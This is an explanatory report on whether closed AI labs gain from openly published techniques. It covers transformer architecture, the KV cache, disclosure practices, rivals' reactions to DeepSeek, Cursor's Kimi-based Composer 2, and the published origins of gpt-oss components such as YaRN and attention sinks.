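# How closed AI labs use openly published techniques, and whether secrecy gives them a lasting advantage

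## How language models are built, and which parts of the method are published

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting it one small piece at a time. Several of the companies that build the strongest models, including OpenAI and Anthropic, keep their training methods secret, but their researchers can read everything that universities and more open companies publish. People disagree about who gains from this arrangement and for how long.

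A closed lab is a developer that withholds the weights of its strongest models (the billions of numbers that training adjusts) and the methods it used to train them. An open lab is a company, institute or university group that publishes its methods, and often its code and weights too. Closed and open labs mostly exchange techniques, which are ways of building, training or running a model that can be described to others. Some techniques spread easily and others hardly spread at all, because of how models work.

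### Tokens, layers and attention

Language models operate on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all current models. It used a shared vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens for English and German. A transformer turns each token into a vector (512 numbers in the paper's base model), passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and converts the result into a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

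A layer in a current model has two main parts. Attention moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward network then processes each position separately. For attention, the model multiplies every token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The names borrow from database search: the model compares one position's query with the keys of other positions, and the closer the match, the more of that position's value it mixes into the result. With the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V, and with d_k standing for the length of a key, the formula is

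Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

The product QKᵀ holds one score for every pair of positions. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so the weights are positive and add up to one; scores of 2 and 0 become weights of about 0.88 and 0.12. Dividing by √d_k keeps the scores moderate. Without it, long vectors tend to give large scores, softmax puts almost all the weight on one position, and learning slows because small changes in the scores barely change the output. A model that generates text also sets the scores for later positions to minus infinity, so each prediction depends only on what came before. Vaswani and colleagues ran eight of these computations, called heads, in parallel in each layer, each with its own matrices.

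Under this formula, longer texts need more computation and more storage. The number of scores grows with the square of the text's length, so a document twice as long needs four times as many. Because later tokens cannot affect earlier ones, the keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows, and a program can store them instead of recomputing them. This store is called the KV cache, and the model rereads it for each new token it generates. In a hypothetical model with 60 layers, whose keys and values each take 8,192 numbers per token per layer, every token adds 2 × 60 × 8,192, or nearly a million, numbers to the cache. At two bytes per number, a 100,000-token document fills almost 200 gigabytes.

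The feed-forward networks hold most of a typical model's weights. In a mixture-of-experts design, a layer has many of these networks, called experts, and a small router sends each token through only a few of them. The model can therefore have more weights and learn more during training without a matching rise in the arithmetic per token. Sebastian Raschka, who writes detailed comparisons of model architectures, gives the figures for DeepSeek V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. Each mixture-of-experts layer has 256 experts for the router to choose from. A token passes through eight of them and one more that every token shares, so the model uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token.

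### Training, hardware and the counting of compute

Training has two broad phases, pretraining and post-training. In pretraining, the developer runs the model over trillions of tokens of text and adjusts its weights to make the actual next token more probable. Post-training turns the result into something people can use. Developers typically tune the model on example answers, then on judgements of which answers are better, and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

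Nearly all of this runs on GPUs, chips that do many multiplications in parallel. A GPU's main memory holds tens or hundreds of gigabytes, enough for weights and a KV cache. Its on-chip memory, right beside the arithmetic units, is far faster but holds only tens of megabytes. Data has to move from main memory to on-chip memory before the chip can calculate with it, and the arithmetic units often sit idle during the transfer. An engineer can therefore speed up a model by reducing the arithmetic or by moving less data between the two memories. FlashAttention, a published way of computing attention, moves less data.

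Researchers measure compute by counting floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications. Training the larger transformer of 2017 took 2.3 × 10¹⁹ of them. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that training DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, took 4 × 10²⁴, more than a hundred thousand times as many.

Researchers can also measure a technique's value in compute. Its compute-equivalent gain is how many times more training compute a lab would need to get the same improvement without the technique. Suppose a lab uses 10²⁴ operations to train a model that scores 60% on a test, and a new technique raises the score to 65% with the same compute. If the old method would have needed 3 × 10²⁴ operations to reach 65%, the gain is 3.

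The measure is limited because a technique's gain can vary with scale. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, points out that the transformer's advantage grows with training compute. The measure also leaves out techniques that make a model cheaper to run. For example, shrinking the KV cache can save a company a lot of money without changing the model's test score.

Still, measuring techniques by the compute they save makes it easier to see what is at stake in keeping them secret. By Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. To make up the difference, those two would need techniques that Anthropic lacks and that make their compute go roughly ten times as far. A technique that all three use equally well doesn't change the ratio.

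### What a lab can publish or withhold

The developer of a language model can release five things: the weights, the code, a written account of the method, the training data, and the record of failed experiments. People often call a model "open" when its developer has released only the weights. The table shows the usual pattern for three kinds of developer, though individual labs depart from it.

| | Closed lab | Open-weight lab | Fully open project |
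|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Withheld | Released | Released, often with checkpoints from earlier in training |
| Code | Withheld | Code to run the model, rarely to train it | Code to run and to train it |
| Written method | An outline at most | Architecture in detail, training in part | All main stages |
| Data | Withheld | Often the size, rarely the mixture | The datasets, or a list of where to get them |
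| Failed experiments | Withheld | Occasional remarks | Some, seldom all |

A lab that releases a model's weights also has to reveal its architecture, usually as readable code, because nobody can run the weights without it. In *The novelty exposed*, Türkoğlu (2026) compared models in transformers, a public code library maintained by the company Hugging Face. The attention code of Alibaba's Qwen3 differs from that of Meta's older Llama by two added lines and two changed ones, apart from an optional switch that is off by default. A competent engineer at a closed lab could try that change within a day. The weights reveal almost nothing directly about which documents went into pretraining, or in what proportions. Architectural techniques are therefore likely to reach closed labs much more readily than data recipes do.

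A published technique is less useful to other labs if nobody has shown that it works. Türkoğlu examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models and counted 73 claims of a new architectural or training technique. Only 19 came with a controlled comparison between runs with and without the technique at the same model size, data and number of tokens. Language models coded the reports and a script checked their quotations, so the exact counts deserve some caution, but the gap between 19 and 73 is wide. A lab that wants to use one of the other 54 techniques has to test it itself.

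Failed experiments are what labs share least and possibly what they spend the most on. Epoch AI reports that most of AI labs' compute spending goes to experiments rather than final training runs. A rival that knew which experiments had failed could skip them. Meta, however, put the logbook of its 2022 OPT training run online, and the OLMoE paper, which describes a fully open mixture-of-experts model, reports from a controlled test that shared experts do not help. DeepSeek V3 still uses a shared expert, and earlier work had found a benefit, so even a published failure may not settle whether a technique would help in a different model.

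### How much each kind of developer discloses

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes GPT-4 as a transformer-style model, pretrained to predict the next token and then tuned with human feedback. It withholds the model's size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method, citing competition and safety. OpenAI's later documents are longer but no more informative on these points. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives about one page to data and training and more than twenty to alignment, meaning tests of whether the model behaves as its developers intend. Outsiders can learn a good deal from such a document about how the model behaves, but almost nothing about which techniques were used to build it.

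Open-weight developers disclose more than closed labs, but they still leave out much about pretraining. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, scored 41 model releases on 24 criteria for the disclosure of pretraining. The 27 open-weight releases averaged 5.19 points. None of them met the criterion for access to training code, and none described its data well enough for someone else to replicate it. The 14 fully open releases averaged 16.07, and all of them scored higher than the best open-weight release. Islam and Zaman acknowledge that part of this difference comes from how they classified the releases, which was partly by whether code and data were available. Because 15 of the 24 criteria concern data, a developer can also score badly despite explaining its architecture in full, as DeepSeek more or less does.

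Türkoğlu's sample of 40 reports is similarly uneven. Of these, 29 state the number of pretraining tokens, 12 state the compute, and 2 describe the data mixture fully enough to rebuild it, though this last count is the least certain. One report gives all three.

Such releases do not qualify as open source under the standard of the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the established definition of open-source software. The standard requires the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied the data recipe.

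Some developers publish their whole training recipe. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) lists every training dataset for download, and the model's Swiss developers also release their training code and major intermediate checkpoints. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a smaller mixture-of-experts model, with 16 billion weights, whose developers released checkpoints, data mixtures and training code for each major stage. These models matter less as competitors than as complete examples that anyone, including a closed lab, can study.

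### Published work is often company work

Companies, as well as universities, publish techniques that closed labs use. Google published the transformer, and every rival then built on it. Six of the paper's eight authors gave a Google affiliation, and the other two did the work while they were at Google. Epoch AI credits Google and OpenAI with several of the field's most notable innovations, including scaling laws, which describe how performance improves with model size, data and compute. DeepSeek, also a company, published multi-head latent attention, a way of shrinking the KV cache. A closed lab that uses published work may therefore be drawing on a university, a commercial rival, or its own researchers' papers from a less secretive period.

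An open model's licence does little to stop closed labs from using its published methods. The licence for Meta's Muse Spark Open requires companies with revenue above $20 million a month to make a separate agreement, and its terms also cover the model's outputs (Lambert, 2026, *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*). But a closed lab can read about the architecture and write its own version without using the weights or outputs.

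### Who was closed and who was open in late 2026

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were closed labs, as was Google for its strongest Gemini models. But OpenAI had released the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, and Google releases those of its smaller Gemma models. Meta was the clearest mixed case. In October 2026 it launched Muse Wonder as a closed model, and a few days later it released the weights of Muse Spark Open, a weaker model.

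The Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (maker of Kimi) and Zhipu AI (maker of GLM) led the open-weight group. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, puts the chip company Nvidia between open-weight and fully open because it releases much but not all of the data behind its Nemotron models. The fully open developers include the Allen Institute for AI (a non-profit that makes the OLMo models), Hugging Face, EleutherAI and the Marin project.

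Closed and open-weight models were not far apart in performance. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the gap in days, using an index that combines many tests. On 3 December 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337, a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, had 323 and was 177 days behind. Raschka could count only from public releases, and closed labs may have reached those scores earlier with unreleased models. The lag also combines the effects of secret techniques, larger budgets and better data, so it cannot by itself show how much of an advantage secrecy gives.

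## How to tell whether a closed lab took a technique from outside

Closed labs rarely say where their techniques come from. If one of their models resembles something in a published paper, the lab's researchers may have read the paper or had the same idea independently, possibly before the paper came out. The paper helped the lab only if it changed what the lab did.

### Four conditions for adoption

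A closed lab has adopted a published technique if four things are true:

1. The technique was public before the lab began using it.
2. The lab had access to it, meaning that someone there had read the paper, run the code or heard about it from someone who had.
3. The lab uses it in models that it trains or sells, and not only in a test.
4. The lab would not have been using it at that time without the publication.

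Documents and dates can, in principle, settle the first three conditions. The last is harder to settle because nobody can observe what would have happened without the publication. The words "at that time" matter too, because a lab with hundreds of researchers would probably find many published techniques by itself eventually. Suppose it would have found one in nine months, and a paper lets it start using the technique in two. The lab has adopted the technique, and the paper has saved it seven months.

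Access is usually the easiest condition to meet, since anyone can download the papers. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said in Core Memory's podcast interview *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025) that he got into AI by reproducing the results of DQN, a published system that learned to play Atari games. He still advises newcomers to spend three to six months on a similar project. Researchers who learned this way bring many published techniques to a closed lab, and probably nobody there records where each one came from.

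### Cases that resemble adoption

When many labs face the same problem on the same hardware, they are likely to find similar solutions independently. For example, any company whose model reads long documents will notice the KV cache filling its GPUs' memory and will look for a way to shrink it. Shared arbitrary details, such as a bug or an odd constant where another number would have worked as well, are better evidence of copying because two teams are unlikely to match on them by chance.

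A lab may also have known the technique before anyone published it. Outsiders tend to miss this because they see when a model came out, not when the lab started using the techniques in it. A model released three months after a paper can easily contain a technique the lab was using before the paper came out. A few days after Google released Gemini 3, Chen told Core Memory that OpenAI already had internal models that performed at that level.

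Labs often change the techniques they adopt. For example, the attention code of Alibaba's Qwen3 differs from that of Meta's Llama by a few lines, which outsiders can see because the code for both models is public. When a lab has adapted a technique, it makes sense to apply the four conditions to the part it kept and count the changes as its own work. If the lab is closed, though, outsiders usually can't tell which parts it kept and which it changed.

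A lab can also use a technique without learning it. An engineer who installs an open software library gets the techniques built into it. A company that starts from another developer's open weights gets that model's architecture and the results of its training. Both cases can meet all four conditions, but they are weak evidence of absorptive capacity, which is a lab's ability to find, test and use knowledge from elsewhere. A company that builds on someone else's weights may be unable to train the next version itself.

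### What each kind of evidence can prove

The table lists kinds of evidence roughly from strongest to weakest, but a well-sourced press report can be stronger than a vague remark by a chief executive.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The lab's own technical document | That the lab uses the technique, and the source if the document cites one | Whether the lab would have found it anyway |
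| Code or weights that the lab released | Use in that model, often in exact detail | Use in the lab's closed models, and often the source |
| Statements by the lab's leaders | That the lab knew of the work, and sometimes that it planned to use it | Whether anyone carried out the plan |
| Hiring | Access to what a person knows | Whether that knowledge was public, and whether the lab used it |
| Press reports | Claims about use that others can try to check | Who the sources are, and often what "use" meant |
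| Changes in price or speed | That the lab probably became more efficient | Which technique was responsible, and where it came from |

Technical documents are better evidence than released code of where a technique came from, because authors cite their sources. Code is better evidence of exactly what a model does. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 confirms that the model used Google's transformer design, but little else about how it was built. The weights of gpt-oss reveal far more about that model, but they don't prove that OpenAI's closed models share its design.

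Hiring is ambiguous evidence because people also carry unpublished knowledge. Chen told Core Memory that Meta had approached half of his direct reports before it hired anyone from OpenAI, and that all of them declined. Others did leave for Meta. Any private research they took with them leaked directly from one company to the other, so a similar technique in a later Meta model would not show whether Meta had used published work.

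A price cut is weak evidence that a lab took a technique from outside, because costs fall quickly anyway. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, written the week after DeepSeek-R1 came out, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year. He wrote that every leading company regularly finds its own improvements, most worth a factor of about 1.2 in compute, some a factor of 2 and a rare one a factor of 10. He also noted that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months after the original GPT-4, did better on almost all benchmarks and cost about a tenth as much to use. That is roughly a sixfold fall per year, and it happened before DeepSeek published V3. A closed lab that cut its prices by three-quarters in the year after V3 would only have kept to the trend, so the cut would not be evidence that it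 had used DeepSeek's methods.

### What rivals said after DeepSeek's releases

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, each with a technical report. Within weeks, senior people at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had commented publicly on their companies' views of the methods. Comments this direct are rare, and they are a good test of the four conditions.

Amodei praised V3's "genuine and impressive innovations", especially its handling of the KV cache and its further development of mixture-of-experts. He said people should have taken notice when V3 appeared, and that "we certainly did", so Anthropic had access to the work and was paying attention to it. He was more careful about use, predicting that US and Chinese labs would soon apply DeepSeek's efficiency innovations "to the extent that US labs haven't already discovered them". This distinguishes techniques labs would adopt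 from ones they had already discovered privately, but Amodei did not say which of DeepSeek's innovations Anthropic already had.

Elsewhere in the essay, Amodei wrote that US companies would soon match DeepSeek's low costs because they were on the same downward trend, not "by copying DeepSeek". He estimated that V3 could have cost an eighth as much to train as US models from a year earlier without being a surprise, because a year's progress would cut the cost by a factor of four and V3 was somewhat worse, which accounted for another factor of two. The two passages are compatible, since a lab can make steady progress and still pick up a rival's improvements. Amodei did have reasons to stress the trend, since he ran a competitor and was arguing that DeepSeek's efficiency did not weaken the case for restricting chip exports to China. His forecast was about US labs in general, and nothing in the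 essay establishes that Anthropic used a particular DeepSeek technique.

Mark Zuckerberg was more open about wanting to borrow. On Meta's 29 January earnings call (Meta, 2025), he said DeepSeek had done a number of novel things that Meta was "still digesting", including advances "that we will hope to implement in our systems". He added that he expected the field to learn something from every new company's launch. His remarks establish that Meta had access to the techniques and intended to use some of them, but not that it did, because engineers who are still digesting a technique may decide against it.

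Zuckerberg also said on the same call that Meta had just finished training a small version of Llama 4, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta crushes Wall Street’s profit targets as Zuckerberg dismisses DeepSeek threat* (2025). Developers normally fix a model's architecture before training, which takes weeks or months, so that model could hardly have taken its design from a report published in late December. Any feature it shared with V3 probably came from Meta's own work or an earlier publication.

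Meta was also not a closed lab at the time. Griffin (2025) pointed out in *Meta gains after Zuckerberg predicts ‘really big year’ in AI* that other companies could build on Llama, as they could on DeepSeek's models. Zuckerberg was therefore describing how one open-weight developer learns from another. His remark bears on closed labs only because Meta later kept some of its models closed, and its engineers still knew what they had read. Outsiders can look for DeepSeek's architectural ideas in Muse Spark Open, but not in the closed Muse Wonder.

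OpenAI's position was different again, because it had already released o1, a reasoning model like R1. In late January 2025 Chen publicly congratulated DeepSeek, writing that its paper showed it had "independently found some of the core ideas" that OpenAI had found on the way to o1. Chen was well placed to know this, and the dates support him. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024, four months before R1, and Chen told Core Memory in December 2025 that the company had bet on reasoning more than two years earlier. If OpenAI was already using those ideas, it cannot have adopted them from DeepSeek's paper. But Chen referred only to "some of the core ideas" and did not list them. If the paper also contained ideas that were new to OpenAI, the company may have adopted those.

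Chen had less basis for saying that DeepSeek's discovery was independent. A paper can explain what a team did, but it is poor evidence of what the team learned elsewhere. DeepSeek had at least seen from o1 that the approach worked, which was useful to know. In a post quoted by International Intrigue, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that it is "(relatively) easy to copy something" already known to work.

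OpenAI also accused DeepSeek of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires similar abilities (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had proof, according to Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Says AI Industry Disruptor DeepSeek May Have Copied Its Work*. OpenAI's terms of service forbid using its outputs to build a rival model. The accusation doesn't contradict Chen's post, because a team can work out a training method for itself and also train on another company's outputs. Training on outputs requires no knowledge of how the other company built its model.

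In early February, soon after R1 came out, OpenAI changed its o3-mini model to show users more of its reasoning (Jackson, 2025, *OpenAI’s o3-mini Model Reveals More of Its Thought Process Behind Responses*). R1 showed users its reasoning, while o1 had shown only the final answer, and Amodei suspected that this was a main reason R1 attracted so much attention. The timing makes it plausible that OpenAI was reacting to DeepSeek. But Amodei noted that displaying the reasoning is a user interface choice, and OpenAI needed no new training technique to do it.

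### When an outsider publishes a lab's secret method

Suppose a closed lab spends $1 billion a year on training compute and finds a method with a compute-equivalent gain of 1.25. It keeps the method secret and uses it in everything it trains. A year later, an outside group publishes the same method, and the lab's rivals need four months to test it and build it into their own training.

The lab had the method to itself for 16 months. During that time, the method made its compute 1.25 times as effective, an advantage worth $250 million a year, or about $330 million in total. After publication, the lab's models are as good as before, but the method no longer gives them an advantage over anyone else's. Under the four conditions, this does not count as adoption, because the lab was using the method before anyone published it.

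The publication may still save the lab money. Perhaps the lab had tried the method only on mid-sized models and was about to spend $30 million to test whether the gain holds for much larger ones. If the paper reports a successful run at the larger size, a $5 million test might be enough, saving the lab $25 million. The paper might also include a better setting for the method, or describe a failed extension that the lab had planned to try. These savings can add up because labs use most of their compute for experiments, which Chen told Core Memory is true of OpenAI.

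If the lab already had the method but switches to the better setting because of the paper, it has adopted that setting. The four conditions therefore work best on small pieces of a technique, since asking only whether the lab "took the method" would miss the gain from the new setting.

In this example the lab loses more than it gains, since $25 million is a tenth of what the method was worth to it each year. A lab that had tested the method on a small model, doubted the result and put it aside would have no advantage to lose, and the paper would give it a reason to start using its own idea. It would then meet the fourth condition but, if the early test counts as use, not strictly the first. Calling this adoption would still be reasonable, because the publication changed what the lab did.

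The history of reasoning models is similar to the main example, although OpenAI had revealed that its method worked by releasing o1. According to Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs*, the subject had no clear founding paper before DeepSeek's report, and researchers had only "potentially misleading blog posts". The report gave them a recipe in which training rewarded the model for correct answers. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* explains that this training did not teach the model to follow reasoning examples that people had chosen. OpenAI could compare the recipe with its own, but developers that had no reasoning model probably gained much more. Amodei thought R1 had been cheap to produce once DeepSeek had V3, and that several companies would be able to make good models of this type for a while.

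### Closed products built on open models

Some closed products are built directly on models that other companies have released. Two cases, Meta's Avocado and Cursor's Composer, drew attention in 2025 and 2026, but the quality of the evidence differs greatly between them.

Bloomberg's *Inside Meta's Tilt From Open Source Toward Make-Money AI Model* (2025) cited unnamed people familiar with Meta's plans, who said Meta was developing a model codenamed Avocado and might launch it as a closed product. The Decoder, summarising Bloomberg's reporting, added that Meta's team was training Avocado using Google's Gemma, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Alibaba's Qwen. The sources were broadly right about Meta's move towards closed models. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that some of Meta's largest new models would remain proprietary, and *Meta Sparks A Price War* reports that Meta later began selling access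 to a closed model, Muse Spark 1.1.

That makes Bloomberg's sources somewhat more credible, but it doesn't confirm their claims about the other companies' models. "Using" a model in training could mean starting from its weights, training on its outputs or having it grade answers. If Meta trained on outputs, it may have gained useful data and behaviour without learning any technique from the three developers. The report is a reasonable lead but too vague to count as evidence of adoption.

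The evidence about Cursor is much better, because it includes an arbitrary detail that independent work would not reproduce. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, launched a coding model called Composer 2 in March 2026 and credited its performance to continued pretraining and reinforcement learning. A developer, Fynn So, then inspected the requests Cursor's software was sending. AI Productivity reports that they contained a model identifier beginning "kimi-k2p5-rl", which pointed to Moonshot AI's open-weight model Kimi K2.5. Moonshot's head of pretraining publicly confirmed that the two models' tokenizers, which split text into tokens, were similar, and questioned whether Cursor had complied with Kimi's licence.

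Cursor then confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Lee Robinson, a vice president at Cursor, said about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 had gone into the Kimi base and the rest into Cursor's own training. Moonshot's official statement, which Willison (2026) reproduced, was friendlier. The company said it was proud to provide the foundation, and that Cursor had access to the model through the hosting company Fireworks AI under an authorised commercial partnership. The licence requires large commercial products to display the model's name prominently, which Cursor had not done at launch. In May, Digital Applied (2026) still described the attribution question as unresolved.

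Composer 2 meets all four conditions, although Cursor took model weights rather than a technique. Kimi K2.5 was public first, and Cursor had access to it and built a product on it. Without it, Cursor would have had to start from another model or pretrain its own. Composer 2.5, which followed in May, used the same Kimi checkpoint, and Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) puts Cursor's own share of the compute at 85%. If this figure and the one for Composer 2 count compute the same way, Cursor's training grew from about three times the compute of the Kimi base to nearly six times. Cursor's share of the credit for the model isn't necessarily 85%, because its training improved a model that could already write code.

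Cursor obtained a trained model this way, which doesn't require knowing how to train one. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the company has begun training new models from scratch on SpaceX's hardware and may soon stop relying on Moonshot's weights. It will then need pretraining techniques of its own or from the literature. Moonshot has also published some pretraining techniques, including MuonClip, which Digital Applied credits with keeping a training run of 15.5 trillion tokens free of crashes.

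## Where the components of gpt-oss and other documented models came from

The gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, were OpenAI's first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Anyone can download the weights and read the code that runs them, and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) cites published sources for most parts of the design. Outsiders can therefore check which components the models use and see which earlier work OpenAI chose to credit.

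### How gpt-oss is built

Both gpt-oss models are mixture-of-experts transformers. The larger one has 36 layers and 116.8 billion weights, and each token uses 5.1 billion of them. Each layer has 128 experts, and the router picks four of them for each token. The smaller model has 24 layers, 32 experts per layer and 20.9 billion weights, of which each token uses 3.6 billion.

Much of the design saves memory. Each layer has 64 query heads but only eight sets of keys and values, so eight heads share each set. This arrangement, called grouped-query attention, shrinks the KV cache to an eighth of its usual size. Every second layer attends only to the latest 128 tokens and can discard the keys and values of older ones. At the maximum length of 131,072 tokens, with two bytes per number, ordinary attention in all 36 layers of the larger model would need a cache of about 77 gigabytes. Grouping cuts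 this to about 10 gigabytes, and the short windows cut it further to about 5.

OpenAI stores the experts' weights in MXFP4, a format that uses four bits per number plus an eight-bit scale for each block of 32 numbers, or 4 + 8/32 = 4.25 bits per weight. The larger model would take up about 234 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, but with its experts in MXFP4 it fits on one 80-gigabyte GPU.

Two more components keep the arithmetic stable and fast. RMSNorm divides each vector by the root mean square of its numbers before a layer processes it, which keeps the numbers in a moderate range. It replaced LayerNorm, an older method that also subtracts the mean and takes more computation. SwiGLU is a form of feed-forward network that passes the output of one learned matrix through a smooth curve, then multiplies the result by the output of another. OpenAI calls its SwiGLU "unconventional" because it limits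 extreme values and adds a shortcut around part of the calculation.

The table lists the first publication of these components and of others explained below. Exact dates for five of them come from *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025), a catalogue of published techniques.

| Component | Purpose | First published | Publisher | From OpenAI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
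| Mixture-of-experts layers | More weights without more arithmetic per token | 2017 | Google | No |
| Alternating full and windowed attention | Smaller KV cache, less arithmetic | 2019–2020 | OpenAI | Yes |
| RMSNorm | Keeps numbers in range | October 2019 | Universities of Edinburgh and Zurich | No |
| SwiGLU | Feed-forward network | February 2020 | Google | No, but OpenAI changed it |
| Rotary position embeddings | Encode word order | Early 2021 | Zhuiyi Technology, a Chinese company | No |
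| Grouped-query attention | Smaller KV cache | May 2023 | Google | No |
| YaRN | Extends a model to longer texts | September 2023 | Nous Research, EleutherAI, University of Geneva | No |
| Attention sinks | Let a head ignore the text | September 2023 | MIT, Meta, Carnegie Mellon, Nvidia | No, but OpenAI uses its own variant |
| MXFP4 | Compact number format | September 2023 | Open Compute Project, a hardware consortium | No |
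| PyTorch | Software for building and training models | 2019 (paper) | Facebook, now Meta | No |
| Triton | Language for writing GPU programs | 2019 | Harvard, IBM | No, but OpenAI later developed it |
| FlashAttention | Faster attention with less memory traffic | May 2022 | Stanford, University at Buffalo | No |

Only one of the twelve components began at OpenAI. Google, a direct competitor, published three of them. Universities developed two without a company and helped develop three more.

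Triton reached OpenAI partly through its first author, Philippe Tillet, who later joined the company. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) lists Tillet among the contributors to the models. OpenAI has also contributed GPU programs for gpt-oss to Triton's public code repository.

The case for adoption is stronger for some components than for others. The details of MXFP4 are arbitrary enough that OpenAI very probably took them from the consortium. Matching them also benefited OpenAI, since chipmakers build support for a shared standard. PyTorch is a piece of software, so OpenAI could not have invented it separately. Adoption is less certain for grouped-query attention, because every lab has a reason to shrink its KV cache and might have arrived at the technique independently.

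YaRN, attention sinks and MXFP4, the newest components in the table, all came out 23 months before gpt-oss. OpenAI's absorption lag for them, the time between a technique's publication and its use in the lab's models, was therefore at most 23 months. It may have been much shorter, since OpenAI could have used all three in closed models first.

### Rotary position embeddings and YaRN

The attention formula doesn't depend on word order. Shuffling the earlier tokens would reorder their scores without changing them, so a transformer needs some other way to represent position. GPT-2 added a learned vector for each position to the token's own vector. Rotary position embeddings instead rotate the queries and keys.

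The method splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and treats every pair as an arrow on a flat surface. It turns the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. If R_m stands for the rotation at position m, then for a query q at position m and a key k at position n,

(R_m q) · (R_n k) = q · (R_{n−m} k)

The score depends on the distance between the two tokens, not on their positions in the text. The pairs turn at different speeds. Fast pairs separate neighbouring words, while slow ones help distinguish a distance of 1,000 tokens from one of 3,000.

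Slow pairs cause trouble when a text is longer than those in training. Suppose a developer trains a model on 4,096-token texts, over which the slowest arrow turns 40 degrees. In a text 32 times as long, it would turn 1,280 degrees, passing through many angles that never occurred in training. Dividing every angle by 32 would bring them back into range, but it would also shrink the angle between neighbouring words to a thirty-second of its usual size, making word order harder for the model to detect.

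YaRN leaves the fast pairs unchanged, because they have already gone through every angle many times in training. It divides the angles of the slow pairs by the full factor and blends the two approaches for pairs in between. It also slightly changes how sharply softmax concentrates the attention weights. OpenAI used YaRN to extend the full-attention layers of gpt-oss to 131,072 tokens.

A Chinese company published rotary embeddings in 2021, but according to Raschka's *From GPT-2 to gpt-oss*, they became widespread only after Meta used them in the original Llama model in 2023. A closed lab that adopted them after that was borrowing a technique Meta had already tested at scale.

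### Attention sinks

An attention head's softmax weights must add up to one, even when nothing in the earlier text is relevant. Trained models commonly put the surplus weight on the first few tokens. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) named these tokens attention sinks in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* and explained why deleting them breaks a model.

They wanted to run a model on an endless stream of text. The obvious method is to keep only the most recent tokens in the KV cache, but performance collapses as soon as the first tokens drop out. The arithmetic of softmax explains this. Suppose the first token has a score of 5 and twenty others have a score of 0. Since e⁵ is about 148, the first token gets 88% of the weight and the others share 12%. Without the first token, the other twenty share 100%, so each one's weight grows more than eightfold even though its score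 is the same.

Xiao and colleagues measured the damage with perplexity, which depends on the probabilities a model gives to the actual next tokens. Lower is better, and a model that gave each of those tokens a probability of one in five would have a perplexity of 5. They ran Llama-2-13B on a 65,000-token book. Its perplexity was 5,158 when the cache held only the latest 1,024 tokens, and 5.40 when it held the first four tokens and the latest 1,020.

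To test whether the first four tokens mattered for their meaning, the researchers replaced them with line breaks. Perplexity rose only to 5.60, which suggests that the cause is their position. Xiao and colleagues think models learn to put surplus attention weight on the first tokens because every later token can attend to them. The effect varies between models. In a separate test, dropping the first tokens raised perplexity from about 12 to 18 for Falcon-7B, and from under 10 to 3,360 for Llama-2-7B.

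Their method, StreamingLLM, keeps the first four tokens permanently and a moving window of recent ones. It also counts positions within the cache rather than within the whole text, so rotary angles stay in the range the model was trained on. On 100 books joined end to end, models from four families kept a stable perplexity over more than 4 million tokens. StreamingLLM was up to 22.2 times as fast per token as recomputing the window for each new token. But the model can't use anything that has left the window, apart from those first four tokens.

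#### Three ways to build in a sink

StreamingLLM works on models that developers have already trained. A developer starting a new model can build the sink in. Evan Miller had proposed one way in a 2023 blog post, *Attention Is Off By One*, which adds 1 to the bottom of the softmax fraction:

weight of token i = e^(xᵢ) / (1 + Σ e^(xⱼ))

Here x stands for the scores. If all the scores are very low, the weights can now add up to almost zero. Xiao and colleagues instead proposed a sink token, a learned placeholder at the start of every training text.

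They compared the two with ordinary softmax by training three models of 160 million weights each. With one initial token kept in the cache, perplexity was 18.49 for ordinary softmax, 19.90 for Miller's version and 18.01 for the sink token, which did best. With four kept, all three scored about 18. The models were tiny, and this comparison used a single text.

OpenAI's version has one learned value, s, for each attention head:

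weight of token i = e^(xᵢ) / (e^s + Σ e^(xⱼ))

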